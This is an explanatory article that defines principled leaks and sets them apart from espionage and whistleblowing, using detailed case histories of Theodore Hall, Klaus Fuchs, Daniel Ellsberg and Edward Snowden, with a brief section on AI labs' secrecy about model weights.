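# Insiders who leak because they judge secrecy illegitimate

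## What is a principled leak, and how does it differ from spying and whistleblowing?

Governments and companies keep secrets by sharing them with a limited number of people and forbidding those people to pass them on. Some break this rule for money, under pressure or out of resentment. Others break it because they believe that the secret should not be kept, or not by the organization that keeps it. The best-known people who gave this reason include Theodore Hall, a physicist who passed atomic bomb data to the Soviet Union in 1944; Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1971 gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War; and Edward Snowden, who in 2013 gave journalists documents on surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA).

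An insider is someone with lawful access to a secret, granted by the body that keeps it. A principled leak is an unauthorised disclosure that an insider makes mainly because he or she believes the secrecy is wrong, rather than for money, under coercion or out of a grudge. The word "mainly" allows for mixed motives, since an official can resent his employer and also sincerely think the public should see a document. The definition applies whether or not the insider was right.

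### Recipient, content and motive

US law does not define "leak", and scholars have not agreed on a definition, according to Mulligan and Elsea (2023) in *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information*, a legal survey for the US Congress. They quote a working definition from the legal scholar David Pozen, who describes a leak as a targeted disclosure by a government insider to a member of the media, outside any formal process and with an expectation of anonymity, of confidential information that law, policy or convention generally forbids the insider to divulge. Snowden's disclosure does not fit this definition because he soon named himself, and Hall's does not because he did not make it to a journalist.

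To distinguish a principled leak from spying or whistleblowing, it helps to ask who received the material, what it contained, and why the insider disclosed it. According to Mulligan and Elsea, US prosecutors consider similar factors when choosing charges.

| Term | Who receives the material | What it contains | Why the person disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | A foreign power, usually covertly | Secrets of use to that power | Any motive |
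| Leak, in the everyday sense | The public, usually through journalists or a website | Any protected information | Any motive |
| Whistleblowing | Someone who could act on it, inside or outside the organisation | Evidence of wrongdoing or danger | Usually to have the harm stopped |
| Principled leak | Anyone not authorised to have it | Any protected information | Mainly a belief that the secrecy is wrong |

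Espionage is defined by who receives the information, whistleblowing largely by its content, and a principled leak by the leaker's motive, so a single act can fall under several of these terms. Hall committed espionage, and by his own account he did it on principle. A leak to the press can also have no principle behind it, as when officials in the Bush administration exposed Valerie Plame as a CIA operative to discredit her husband, a case Delmas (2015) recalls in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*.

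Writers disagree about where to draw the lines between leaking, spying and whistleblowing. *Why Spy Now?* (Wilder, 2017), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, separates whistleblowers, who use legal channels, from leakers, who bypass them. It then uses "spying" to cover both leakers and foreign agents. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study of 209 offenders for the US Defense Department, counts leaks as one of five overlapping types of espionage and discusses Snowden as an example of that type. Delmas calls him a "government whistleblower". These labels imply a judgment, which is a good reason to describe the recipient, content and motive of a disclosure separately.

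Delmas distinguishes traitors from whistleblowers by their purpose. Traitors try to undermine the core resources a state uses to protect itself, such as its armed forces and intelligence agencies, while government whistleblowers challenge how the state allocates or uses its power, including what it decides to keep secret. The distinction fits Ellsberg and Snowden well but fits Hall poorly, because he said he wanted to change who held power over the bomb and pursued that aim by giving a military secret to another state.

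A good motive also may not protect a leaker from conviction. The Espionage Act of 1917, the statute US prosecutors most often use in these cases, bans, among other things, obtaining certain defence information with "intent or reason to believe" that it will be used to injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation. A person can have reason to believe that and still act from conscience. Mulligan and Elsea write that, as of May 2023, no defendant had been acquitted on the ground that the public interest in the information justified the disclosure.

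### Three objections to a secret

An insider may object that a secret hides wrongdoing, that its keepers withhold it from people entitled to know, or that it gives one holder exclusive control of a technology.

Peter Buxtun objected to hidden wrongdoing at the US Public Health Service, where he worked. In its Tuskegee experiment, doctors observed Black men with syphilis and left the disease untreated. Buxtun filed two official protests and then went to the press, and Delmas notes that nobody sued him for it. Kumar and Santoro (2017) have this sort of case in mind in *A justification of whistleblowing*, where they hold that a disclosure serves the public interest insofar as it reveals an injustice, or a violation of a civil or political right, that some members of a polity suffer without knowing it.

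Snowden objected to the NSA's domestic surveillance partly because he considered it illegal, but his objection did not depend on that. Two federal judges disagreed about whether the surveillance was lawful, and Delmas reports that Snowden thought the public should have known about the programme either way. The objection is that voters or legislators never had the chance to debate a policy carried out in their name. It supports disclosure only to the group with a right to the information. If that group is the legislature, a closed committee hearing might be enough.

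Hall had yet another reason. In a written statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke ‘Monopoly’ in 1944*, he said he had worried about "the dangers of an American monopoly of atomic weapons" if a depression followed the war. This is the monopoly objection, the belief that no single holder should have exclusive control of a technology, even if the holder has broken no rule. Someone who objects on these grounds wants the technology to have a second holder, or many. Hall feared what a sole possessor might do later, and did not accuse the United States of an offence. Under Kumar and Santoro's condition, such a person has nothing to reveal, since nobody has yet suffered a wrong, and an inspector who looked into the complaint would find no misconduct to correct.

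### How secrecy binds insiders, and what an AI company keeps secret

The sociologist Edward Shils, quoted in *Secrecy*, defined secrecy in 1956 as "compulsory withholding of knowledge, reinforced by the prospect of sanctions for disclosure". States compel it mainly through classification. Officials mark information whose release they think would damage national security, and only people with a security clearance may see it. Many of those people also take an oath not to disclose it. In the United States, disclosing national defence information is punishable by up to ten years in prison, according to a legal summary by the Congressional Research Service. Employees may also be disciplined for leaks of any kind, though whistleblower protections offer some relief. No single US statute forbids every disclosure of classified information, but the Espionage Act can apply even to a document that nobody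 has marked as classified.

Company confidentiality rests mainly on contract. Employees sign agreements not to disclose the firm's information, and the firm can dismiss or sue anyone who breaks them. Stealing trade secrets can also be a crime. The same moral conflicts arise, as in Wilder's example of the tobacco executive who helped a reporter show that his former employer had suppressed evidence about cigarettes' addictive components, which it knew about and manipulated.

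Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, keep different kinds of secrets, and an employee might object to them in different ways. Some are information about risk, such as test results or accidents. Others are the models themselves, above all their weights, which are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until a model can handle language, code or images. As Shivam explains in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, most leading companies keep their weights private and let customers use the model only through an application or a programming interface. Other developers publish what are called open weights, which anyone can download. (Open source would also require access to the training data and the full method.) Whoever holds the files can run and modify the model, and the developer can neither monitor that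 use nor recall the files.

Wanting weights to be open is a common and respectable opinion in the industry. Shivam describes an open letter of July 24, 2026, that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others signed and that Google and OpenAI later backed. The signatories argued, among other things, that open-weight models keep the gains from AI from concentrating in a few businesses. This is close to the monopoly objection, and the signatories act on it by lobbying. An employee's agreement with them is not evidence that the employee is inclined to steal weights.

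### Legitimacy as a belief

Secrecy is legitimate, in the sense used here, if the people bound by it judge that those keeping the secret are right to do so. This usage goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, who treated legitimacy as something that people subject to a rule believe about it. Legitimacy differs from legality, which depends on statutes and contracts, and from justification, which depends on whether good reasons in fact support the secrecy.

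An insider's belief about whether secrecy is legitimate can be sincere but poorly founded, whether he keeps the secret or reveals it. The US government maintained that releasing the Pentagon Papers endangered troops and the nation's safety, but Delmas observes that no empirical evidence emerged to support this. An official who kept the papers secret because he trusted that claim would have believed in the legitimacy of a secret whose justification was weak. Hall, who revealed secrets, still defended his decision in essence in old age, but The Independent's *Obituary* quotes him as admitting that he had been mistaken about "the nature of the Soviet state". His rejection of the American monopoly may have been sincere, but it rested in part on an error about the country he was helping.

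Judging secrecy illegitimate changes how an insider reasons about disclosure. The philosopher Joseph Raz describes some duties as exclusionary, meaning that they give a person both a reason to act and a reason not to weigh the considerations on the other side. Delmas thinks the duty of secrecy looks like one of these. On that view, an insider who accepts the duty does not ask of each document whether the public would be better off seeing it. Once he stops accepting the duty, he begins to ask, and only fear of punishment, loyalty to colleagues, or the practical difficulty of getting the material out still holds him back. He can reach this point without rejecting the whole system, since he may think classification is proper in general but find one secret intolerable.

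Research on workplace surveillance offers some indirect evidence that such beliefs affect compliance. Wilder reports that people dislike surveillance, but most will tolerate some of it if they believe it is necessary for safety and order and experience it as fair and transparent. Surveillance that they see as control for its own sake leads to resentment and hidden protest. However, keeping an employer's secrets is a different burden from being monitored at work, so the comparison can only suggest what to look for.

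### The trouble with stated motives

The definition of a principled leak depends on motive, but in nearly every case the evidence about motive is mostly what the leaker said afterwards. The Independent's obituarist warns that there is really only Hall's own word for how and why he became a spy, and Hall told his story in the mid-1990s, half a century after the events. A Soviet telegram of November 1944, which American codebreakers later read, is good evidence that he met an agent and handed over a report, but the explanation of why he did so comes from Hall himself.

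He also had reasons to choose his words carefully. In the statement the Los Angeles Times quoted, he admitted no specific act of espionage and said he had expected only "a very limited contact", to let the Soviets know that the bomb project existed. The obituary describes bundle after bundle of documents over several months. Both may be true if he went further than he first intended, but a man defending himself later would also be likely to stress a modest beginning.

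To judge a source's motives, Wilder explains, intelligence officers note how he sees himself and then test his stated motive against the tangible and emotional benefits he actually received. Emotional benefits are harder to assess than payment, because Wilder regards attention as the main reward for many leakers and counts infamy as well as fame. Even a ruined career can then count as a reward, which makes it hard to say what would be evidence of sincerity. Her article is also deliberately about self-serving spies and sets the "genuinely heroic" ones aside. The philosopher Stephen Nathanson, whom Delmas quotes, looked at Snowden's large personal sacrifice and saw no sign of any motive but concern for his country.

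Motives are hard to establish even when a study covers many cases. Herbig's study codes motives from open published sources, and much of the information about motive in those sources probably comes from offenders, their lawyers and their prosecutors. Her summary lists money, divided loyalties, disgruntlement, ingratiation and the wish for recognition, but not a belief that the secrecy itself is wrong, so a principled leaker might well be counted under another motive.

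An insider's conduct at the time is better evidence of motive than later testimony. Relevant evidence includes whether the insider took money, first tried an internal channel (an authorised route for raising a concern, such as a manager or an inspector general), and released material that matched the complaint. Even this evidence may cover only part of a disclosure. Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, told a superior about the detention of 15 Iraqis for printing critical literature, and he told her to "drop it". She later gave WikiLeaks more than 750,000 documents. Her complaint supports a principled motive for releasing the papers on those detentions, but is much weaker evidence of her motive for releasing the rest.

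## Why did Theodore Hall give the Soviet Union the design of the atomic bomb?

Late in life, Theodore Hall said he had wanted to prevent an American monopoly on atomic weapons. Soviet intelligence reports from 1944 partly support this account. They also indicate that he trusted the Soviet Union more than other countries and that he offered continuing help at his first meeting with a Soviet agent.

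### From Harvard to Los Alamos

Hall grew up in New York, where his father's fur business suffered in the Great Depression. His brother Edward, an engineer eleven years older, taught him algebra, brought home left-wing literature and changed both their surnames from Holtzberg to avoid anti-Semitism, according to the memoir and obituaries reprinted in Spartacus Educational's *Theodore Hall*. At Harvard, Hall joined the John Reed Society, a Marxist student club, and roomed with Saville Sax, whom Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets* describes as a fervent communist and aspiring writer.

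One of Hall's professors, John Van Vleck, recommended him for war work, and an interviewer told him only that the job was secret and important. Before leaving Harvard, Hall told Sax about it. According to The Nation's *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal*, the two guessed that the job involved a new weapon and worried, before Hall knew what he would be building, that the United States was leaving out its Soviet ally. On January 28, 1944, aged 18, Hall arrived at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory of the Manhattan Project, which was building the American atomic bomb.

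Los Alamos developed two designs. In the uranium bomb, later dropped on Hiroshima, a gun fired one piece of uranium into another to form a critical mass, the amount that can sustain a chain reaction. Hall helped to determine that amount. In the plutonium bomb, later dropped on Nagasaki, explosives around a plutonium core compressed it evenly from all sides, a method called implosion. Hall also carried out experiments for this design, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Theodore Hall*, and led a team working on it at 18, according to the Guardian's obituary.

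### The approach in New York

In October 1944 Hall took leave to spend his 19th birthday with his family in New York, where he and Sax looked for someone who could contact Moscow. Hall tried the office of the American Communist Party. The Soviets at first suspected an FBI trap, but the pair eventually met Sergei Kurnakov, who wrote on military affairs for a Soviet paper. Kurnakov was not a KGB officer, but the KGB gave him significant responsibilities for some of its networks, according to the CIA's *Venona Part II Selected Messages 1939 1957*.

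The Soviet intelligence station in New York reported the contact to Moscow in a telegram of November 12, 1944, translated in the Wilson Center's *Venona New York KGB 1944*. Hall had given Kurnakov a report on Los Alamos and named the key people working there. The next day he sent Sax to the Soviet consulate with a copy, hoping to meet someone more competent sooner. Because Hall had to leave for Los Alamos within two days, the consulate officers quickly decided to have Kurnakov sound him out, reassure him and arrange further contact. Hall left a photograph of himself and agreed on a meeting place.

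According to the telegram, Hall decided to hand over the report "on the advice of his colleague" Sax. The Guardian's obituary also traces the idea of telling the Russians to a conversation between the two friends, but Hall's widow, Joan, described him debating the question with himself. Both may be true, but Sax's part is easy to miss in the later accounts. He encouraged Hall, came from a Communist family, and was willing to carry the papers.

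### What Hall passed

Soviet intelligence gave Hall the code name Mlad ("young") and Sax the name Star ("old"). The friends set their meeting times with coded references to Walt Whitman's *Leaves of Grass*. In late 1944 they met in New Mexico, where Hall gave Sax a sheet of paper describing the implosion principle, and Sax took it to Kurnakov in New York. Historians had long credited two other Los Alamos spies, the physicist Klaus Fuchs and the machinist David Greenglass, with first revealing implosion. According to the Los Angeles Times, Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel concluded in their 1997 book *Bombshell* that Hall had revealed it before either man.

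Hall later suggested that meetings with a woman would look more natural, and Lona Cohen, an American communist, became his courier. He wrote one report on a newspaper, using milk as invisible ink. A Soviet officer complained that he could not make out several words but called the material highly valuable. In May 1945 the New York station told Moscow that Hall had supplied a list of eight project sites and a brief description of four ways to produce uranium-235. That August, shortly after the bombs fell on Japan, Cohen carried more of his papers out of New Mexico in a box of tissues. When security men searched passengers at the station, she handed one of them the box while pretending to look for her ticket.

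After the war, Hall went to study at the University of Chicago and, according to the museum's biography, passed the Soviets information about the hydrogen bomb from there. The Guardian's obituary says he broke off contact in late 1949 because of his growing distaste for military uses of nuclear physics. The Soviet Union had tested its own bomb that August, so the timing would also fit a decision to stop because the American monopoly he had wanted to end was over.

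### Venona, and why Hall was never charged

The US Army had been collecting encrypted Soviet diplomatic messages since 1939. When its analysts began to study them, in the project later called Venona, they discovered that some dealt with espionage (U.S. Department of Defense, *Venona Story*, 2019). The November 1944 telegram exposed Hall because the station had used his real name instead of the code name used in every other message about him.

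Accounts differ on when the codebreakers read the message. The Guardian's obituary gives April 1961, which is the date on the surviving translation. But the FBI was pursuing Hall by April 1950, and The Nation dates his identification to 1949. The 1961 date is probably that of a reissue, since several neighbouring translations in the collection are labelled as reissues.

In March 1951 FBI agents questioned Hall and Sax separately for three hours in Chicago, and both denied spying. Neither was charged. The usual explanation is that prosecutors had little evidence besides the telegrams, which they could not use in court without revealing that the United States had broken the Soviet code. Harry Gold, a Soviet courier who had confessed, could not identify Hall.

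The Nation finds this unconvincing. The historian Peter Kuznick points out that prosecutors convicted Julius Rosenberg, another atomic spy, while keeping the Venona codebreaking secret, and that they charged Rosenberg's wife partly to make him confess. They could have tried the same with Hall's wife, Joan. Moscow already knew about Venona from a spy in the building where the codebreaking took place.

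The article's own explanation is that the Air Force needed Edward Hall, by then a major designing missile engines, and that Theodore's arrest would have made Edward unemployable on secret work. It draws on Edward's 103-page FBI file. In January 1951 the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, told the general who headed the Air Force's investigations office about the suspicions against Theodore. FBI agents interviewed Edward that June, and the Air Force promoted him soon afterwards. By February 1952 the FBI had effectively dropped the case. This explanation is plausible but circumstantial, since the article cites no order to stop the investigation and the Air Force says it has no record of the general's correspondence. Gusterson (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, accepts both explanations, and they are compatible.

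Hall was never tried, so no court tested the account he gave of himself after the government released the telegrams in the mid-1990s.

### His reasons in 1944 and afterwards

Kurnakov's November 1944 report to Moscow, reproduced by Spartacus Educational, is the closest thing to a statement of motive from the time. Kurnakov wrote that he asked Hall why he thought it necessary to disclose American secrets for the Soviet Union's sake. Hall replied that no other country "could be entrusted with such a terrible thing". Since nobody could take the weapon away from the other countries, he said, Moscow should know about it and follow its progress, so that at a peace conference it would not be "in the position of a blackmailed power".

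The fear of blackmail is close to the monopoly objection, but the first part of Hall's answer, read literally, implies that he would have accepted a Soviet monopoly. The wording may be partly Kurnakov's. He was writing to superiors who suspected a trap, so he had a reason to make Hall sound devoted. But Hall described similar sympathies in a 1997 memorandum. He recalled believing that socialism had achieved great successes in production, education and health care. He had divided the world into fascist "bad guys" and "good guys", who ranged from Roosevelt's supporters to Communists and Trotskyists.

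In the 1997 statement about monopoly, Hall linked the danger to a postwar depression but did not explain the link. Joan Hall explained it in a 2003 memoir. When she asked him in 1947 about his decision, he said he had feared that the United States "might become a very reactionary power after the war" and use a nuclear monopoly to dictate to the rest of the world. He later told her that he had watched fascism rise in European countries ruined by the Depression, and an anti-Semitic far right emerge in the United States. He thought that only the war had revived the American economy, and that peace might bring back the slump and, with it, a Nazi-style takeover.

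Her account deserves some weight, because the conversation she describes happened only three years after the events, when he had no public reputation to defend. But she wrote it down more than half a century later, and she approved of what he had done.

Hall's later explanations are not fully consistent. His widow remembered him saying that even a mistake that ruined his life would be better than failing to act through timidity, but in the 1997 memorandum he recalled "very little risk to myself". In a radio interview he said he had not been interested in helping the Soviet Union, which is hard to reconcile with Kurnakov's report. Gusterson writes that Hall later described a compassionate wish to save the Soviet people from nuclear attack. In all of these versions Hall feared what the United States might do with the bomb, and they differ mainly in how much of his attachment to the Soviet Union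 he admits.

The evidence from 1944 most undermines Hall's 1997 claim that he had meant only to tell the Soviets that the project existed. According to Kurnakov's report, Hall already believed that the Soviet Union was working on its own bomb, and he regarded the basic principle as common knowledge. He thought the progress of the experiments was what mattered, and he proposed further meetings to report on it. The photograph and the agreed meeting place also suggest that he expected to continue. If Kurnakov reported him accurately, Hall offered to take on a larger role rather than drifting into it.

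Sources disagree about whether he was a Communist at the time. A US Energy Department history calls him "a long-time communist", like Fuchs. The 1944 telegram calls him a "gymnast", which the translators thought might be code for a member of the Young Communist League. His biographer Dave Lindorff told MR Online that Hall was not a Communist while he was spying and joined the party after the war, for only a few months.

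Hall's sympathies matter more here than his membership because they help explain which country he chose. His objection to a monopoly on the bomb doesn't by itself explain why he preferred one country over another as the second to have it. Hall chose the Soviet Union because he saw it as an excluded ally and, at 19, thought it could be trusted with the bomb.

### Klaus Fuchs

Fuchs gave the Soviets much of the same material, but his political commitment long predated the project. Born in Germany in 1911, he joined the Communist Party as a student and fled to England in 1933 as the Nazis took power. By the time he became a British citizen in 1942, he had volunteered his services to the Soviet embassy in London. Two years later he moved to Los Alamos with a group of British scientists and passed on sketches and dimensions of the bomb. He continued to spy after returning to Britain. A decrypted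 telegram led investigators to him, and he confessed in January 1950. He served nine years of a 14-year sentence and settled in East Germany.

Fuchs began spying when an American monopoly on the bomb was still a distant prospect, so his decision can be explained without a fear of one. Hall's left-wing sympathies and his fear of a monopoly are harder to separate, because he had the sympathies before he went to Los Alamos and formed his objection to a monopoly there. Hall later broke with the Soviets of his own accord, while Fuchs continued intermittently until he was caught. This suggests that Hall's spying depended more on the particular secret and less on a general duty to the Soviet cause, though the evidence is modest because he may also have stopped out of fear.

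### How much did the spies speed up the Soviet bomb?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. It resembled the plutonium bomb that Hall and Fuchs had both described. Gibson (2025) writes in *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies*, a Los Alamos laboratory article, that Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass "enabled the Soviet success". Albright and Kunstel estimate that Hall and Fuchs together saved the Soviets two to five years. Gusterson's estimate, which is also not for Hall alone, is about two years, a figure the *Bulletin* corrected from five.

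His share is hard to isolate because so many people passed so much material to Moscow. Besides Hall, Fuchs and Greenglass, a fourth spy worked at Los Alamos, the Army technician Oscar Seborer, whose role became public only in 2019. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a set of notes on Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, reports that Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb project, was reviewing about 3,000 pages of newly acquired espionage material in September 1944, before Hall had approached anyone. It also reports that a physicist who joined the Soviet office handling such papers after the war found about 10,000 pages in its safes.

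Hall and Fuchs also made each other's information more valuable. Neither knew that the other was spying, so where their reports agreed, the Soviets had independent confirmation. Albright and Kunstel argue that Hall also filled critical gaps in what Fuchs had provided about implosion. If so, he did more than confirm Fuchs's reports.

The number of stolen documents alone is a poor measure of their usefulness. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) describes a secret history that Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, wrote in 1952. Bethe concluded that nearly every important assumption about the hydrogen bomb known to Fuchs in 1946 had turned out to be wrong. If the Soviets had relied on those assumptions, they would have wasted their effort. This does not reduce the value of the information about the plutonium bomb, which worked.

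### Colleagues who shared the worry

The Nation names three other Manhattan Project scientists who, like Hall, worried about a postwar American monopoly: Niels Bohr, Leo Szilard and Joseph Rotblat. None of them gave secrets to the Soviets.

In 1944 Bohr, a Danish Nobel laureate, urged President Franklin Roosevelt to share information about the project with the Soviets, hoping that an early understanding might prevent an arms race. Roosevelt did not take the advice, and the FBI monitored Bohr for giving it.

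In July 1945, Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist at the project's Chicago laboratory, organised a petition that about 70 scientists signed. It asked President Harry Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had refused to surrender on published terms. The petition was mainly about using the bomb, not sharing it with the Soviets, so it is less comparable to Hall's case.

Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos from Britain, resigned in late 1944, at about the time Hall began to spy. The Nation attributes his departure to the exclusion of the Soviets. Rotblat later gave more weight to learning that Germany was not close to having a bomb, which removed his reason for working on one.

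Bohr's proposal resembles what Hall said in 1997 he had intended, since both involved telling the Soviets about the project. But Bohr left the decision to the president, while Hall made it himself, partly because a 19-year-old could not get a meeting at the White House as a famous physicist could. Still, there is no sign that Hall approached a senior colleague or tried any other route. Gusterson concludes that Hall never sought to change American policy from within because he had little faith in the American state.

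Hall may have been less free to resign than Rotblat was. According to Kurnakov's report, he was about to be drafted and expected to stay at Los Alamos in uniform. Even if he had left, the monopoly would have remained. Sax also gave him practical help. Hall had a confidence that he later regretted, and in 1997 he described his younger self as "immature, inexperienced and far too sure of myself".

Hall did more than Bohr to end the American monopoly sooner, but whether that could justify giving away the design is a separate question. The comparison is also incomplete. Bohr, Szilard and Rotblat are known because they lobbied, petitioned or resigned. Other scientists may have had the same fear and kept working, and no one knows how many did.

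## What did Ellsberg and Snowden release, and what did they think was wrong with the secrecy?

Daniel Ellsberg and Edward Snowden gave their documents to journalists, whereas Hall had gone to a foreign government. Ellsberg released a history of officials' past decisions about Vietnam, and Snowden released files on surveillance that was still going on. Both objected mainly that the government had withheld information the American public was owed.

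### What the Pentagon Papers showed

Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, commissioned the study in 1967. He had come to believe that the United States should withdraw its troops from Vietnam and seek a negotiated peace. He hoped a record of how the country had become involved would help later officials avoid similar mistakes, according to Kobrick (2019) in *The Pentagon Papers in the Federal Courts*, a history written for the federal judiciary. A Pentagon task force worked from Defense Department, State Department and CIA documents and finished in 1969. The study covered 1945 to 1967 and ran to 47 volumes and about 7,000 pages. The Defense Department classified it top secret and made only 15 copies.

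The first newspaper articles dealt with 1964 and 1965, when President Lyndon Johnson widened the war. In August 1964, after reports of North Vietnamese attacks on US Navy ships, Congress passed the Tonkin Gulf Resolution, which authorised escalation. The study showed that the United States had been secretly raiding North Vietnam for months beforehand, and that officials had drafted the resolution before the reported attacks. By September the administration had decided it would have to bomb North Vietnam, while Johnson was running for election as the candidate of restraint. In April 1965 he decided to use American ground troops for offensive operations and hid the change from the public.

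Government Executive's *National Archives posts declassified Pentagon Papers online* (2011) notes that the Kennedy administration, like Johnson's, escalated the war while pledging not to expand it. The newspapers described misleading statements by every administration since Harry Truman's. North Vietnam presumably knew who had been raiding it, so by 1971 secrecy about the raids mainly kept Americans from learning of them.

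### How Ellsberg's view changed, and what he held back

Ellsberg, a former Marine with a Harvard doctorate, had helped to plan the Vietnam War at the Pentagon and at RAND, a think tank that advised it. AARP reports that he called himself a "dedicated cold warrior" and concluded on his first trip to Vietnam, in about 1961, that American prospects there were grim. He still supported the war, and in 1965 he tried to rejoin the Marines to fight in it. When they turned him down, he went to Vietnam as a civilian.

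According to Kobrick, Ellsberg developed serious doubts in 1967, the year he began writing much of the study's section on Kennedy. In 1969, back at RAND, he asked to see its copies of the finished work. Leslie Gelb, who had helped recruit him for the project, was reluctant but agreed after another colleague, Morton Halperin, spoke up for him. Ellsberg read the whole study, came to see it as evidence of "lying by four Presidents", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Pentagon Papers*, and then began to photocopy it. But the magazine also reports that he had already leaked at least one classified document to the New York Times in 1968, so reading the full study cannot by itself explain why he was willing to break the rules.

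After members of Congress declined to release the study, it reached the Times reporter Neil Sheehan in March 1971. The Intercept (2023) reports that Sheehan lied to Ellsberg while obtaining it, so Ellsberg may have had less control over the first publication than in the usual account. The Times published its first article on June 13. Ellsberg then went into hiding and arranged for copies to reach other newspapers. He also sent one to Senator Mike Gravel, who read from it at a late-night subcommittee meeting, putting it on the public record, according to POV.

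Ellsberg kept four volumes from the press. According to the University of Texas Press, they covered the war's diplomacy between 1964 and 1968, including 13 major peace contacts and initiatives, and Ellsberg conceded that they were especially sensitive. Negotiations to end the war were still going on in 1971, and publishing the record of earlier secret contacts could have made governments and intermediaries less willing to talk. By holding these volumes back, Ellsberg accepted that officials could rightly keep some secrets about the war. The National Archives (2011) released the complete study 40 years after the leak, including 2,384 pages missing from Gravel's edition.

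### What the courts decided about the papers

On June 15, 1971, at the Justice Department's request, Judge Murray Gurfein temporarily stopped the Times from publishing more of the study. His order was a prior restraint, which blocks publication beforehand instead of punishing it afterwards. The civilian federal government had never before stopped a newspaper this way. The Washington Post began its own series three days later, and the government sued it too.

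In a sealed brief to the Supreme Court, government lawyers listed documents that they said could, if published, hinder peace negotiations, damage relations with allies and interfere with talks about prisoners of war. Ellsberg had held back the volumes about negotiations, so he and the government partly agreed about what was most sensitive. Gurfein and a second trial judge, Gerhard Gesell, both heard government witnesses and found that the government had failed to prove serious harm to national security.

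On June 30, 1971, the Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers by six votes to three. Its brief unsigned opinion in *New York Times Co. v. United States* held that the government had not met the "heavy burden" of justifying a prior restraint. The six justices in the majority gave different reasons. Hugo Black and William Douglas thought the Constitution ruled out such orders altogether. William Brennan would have allowed one only on proof that publication would inevitably and immediately cause something comparable to endangering a troopship at sea. Byron White and Potter Stewart thought a restraint could sometimes be proper, but that the government had not shown irreparable injury. Thurgood Marshall objected that no statute authorised the restraint. The three dissenters thought the courts had moved too fast.

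The ruling allowed newspapers to publish, but it did not decide whether the government could prosecute them afterwards. White wrote that he believed the Espionage Act allowed such prosecutions. The justices also did not decide whether Ellsberg had committed a crime by copying the study and giving it away. A grand jury had already indicted him for theft and espionage, and it later charged Anthony Russo, who had helped him photocopy the study.

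Their trial began in January 1973 and collapsed because of how the government had investigated Ellsberg. After the leak, the White House had set up a unit, nicknamed the Plumbers, to stop further leaks and gather information on the two men. Its members broke into the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist but found nothing useful, according to the Los Angeles Times' *William Matthew Byrne Jr., 75; U.S. Judge Presided Over Trial*. Prosecutors disclosed the burglary on April 26, 1973. A few days later the trial judge, Matthew Byrne, revealed that one of Nixon's top aides had offered him the job of FBI director while the case was before him.

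Byrne refused to dismiss the case over the job offer. Then the government admitted that the FBI had overheard Ellsberg on a wiretap of Halperin's home telephone, and that the tapes and logs had disappeared from government files. According to Time's *Pentagon Papers*, Byrne had demanded an account of all such eavesdropping a year earlier. In May he declared a mistrial and dismissed the charges because of the government's misconduct, so no jury decided whether Ellsberg's reasons excused him. Time observed that the dismissal left the legality of Ellsberg's actions unresolved.

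### The telephone programme and the secret reading of the law

On June 5, 2013, the Guardian published the first Snowden article, which revealed that the NSA was collecting records of most Americans' telephone calls. These records, often called metadata, showed which numbers had been in contact, when, and for how long, but not what anyone said. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) explains how the system worked. The board is an independent executive-branch body that reviews counterterrorism measures.

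Certain telephone companies sent the NSA new records every day, and the agency kept them for five years. An analyst could search them only after one of 22 designated officials found reasonable suspicion that a number was associated with terrorism. The analyst could then retrieve every number in contact with that one, the contacts of those numbers, and their contacts in turn. If each telephone had 100 contacts and none overlapped, one search would take in about a million numbers.

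The NSA had begun collecting the records soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001, on the president's authority alone. In May 2006 the government persuaded the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears surveillance requests in closed session, to approve the collection of nearly all the companies' call records under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. That section let the FBI obtain a business's records if they were "relevant" to an investigation. In effect, the government treated everyone's records as relevant because a few might later help to identify a terrorist.

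Anyone could read Section 215, but the public could not have known that the government understood it this way. The court issued detailed orders about how the NSA could use the records, but none of its judges wrote an opinion explaining why the programme was lawful until August 29, 2013, almost three months after the leak. Meanwhile, Congress twice postponed the expiry of Section 215 without amending it. The board thought the government should have publicly stated its intentions when it sought renewal. It argued that the operational details of a surveillance programme may need to be secret, but that its purpose and legal framework should be open to debate.

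### What Snowden took, and what journalists published

Snowden, an NSA contractor in Hawaii, gave documents to journalists in Hong Kong, including Glenn Greenwald, who wrote the first articles, and the filmmaker Laura Poitras. Besides the telephone records, the early articles described a second programme, in which the government collected the content of calls and emails by targeting foreigners abroad. That programme could also collect the communications of Americans in contact with the targets.

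The most quoted figure for what Snowden took is 1.5 million documents. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures of Former National Security Agency Contractor* (2016) says he removed more than that from two classified networks. The reporter Charlie Savage disagrees. In a passage quoted in emptywheel's national-security blog post *One-Fifth of Documents Edward Snowden Stole Were Blank* (2017), he says investigators established only that Snowden had "touched" about 1.5 million files, mainly ones that his search program had indexed. According to the Century Foundation, senior intelligence officers have repeatedly said they could only guess how many Snowden took.

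The Defense Intelligence Agency, which produced the figure, also left out 374,000 blank documents that Snowden had downloaded from an army message system. With them, the total would be almost 1.9 million. As emptywheel argues, nobody downloads hundreds of thousands of blank files to leak them, so the total is poor evidence of what he meant to disclose. The downloads do suggest that he collected in bulk, without reading everything first. The committee likewise thought that even Snowden probably did not know the full contents of what he had removed.

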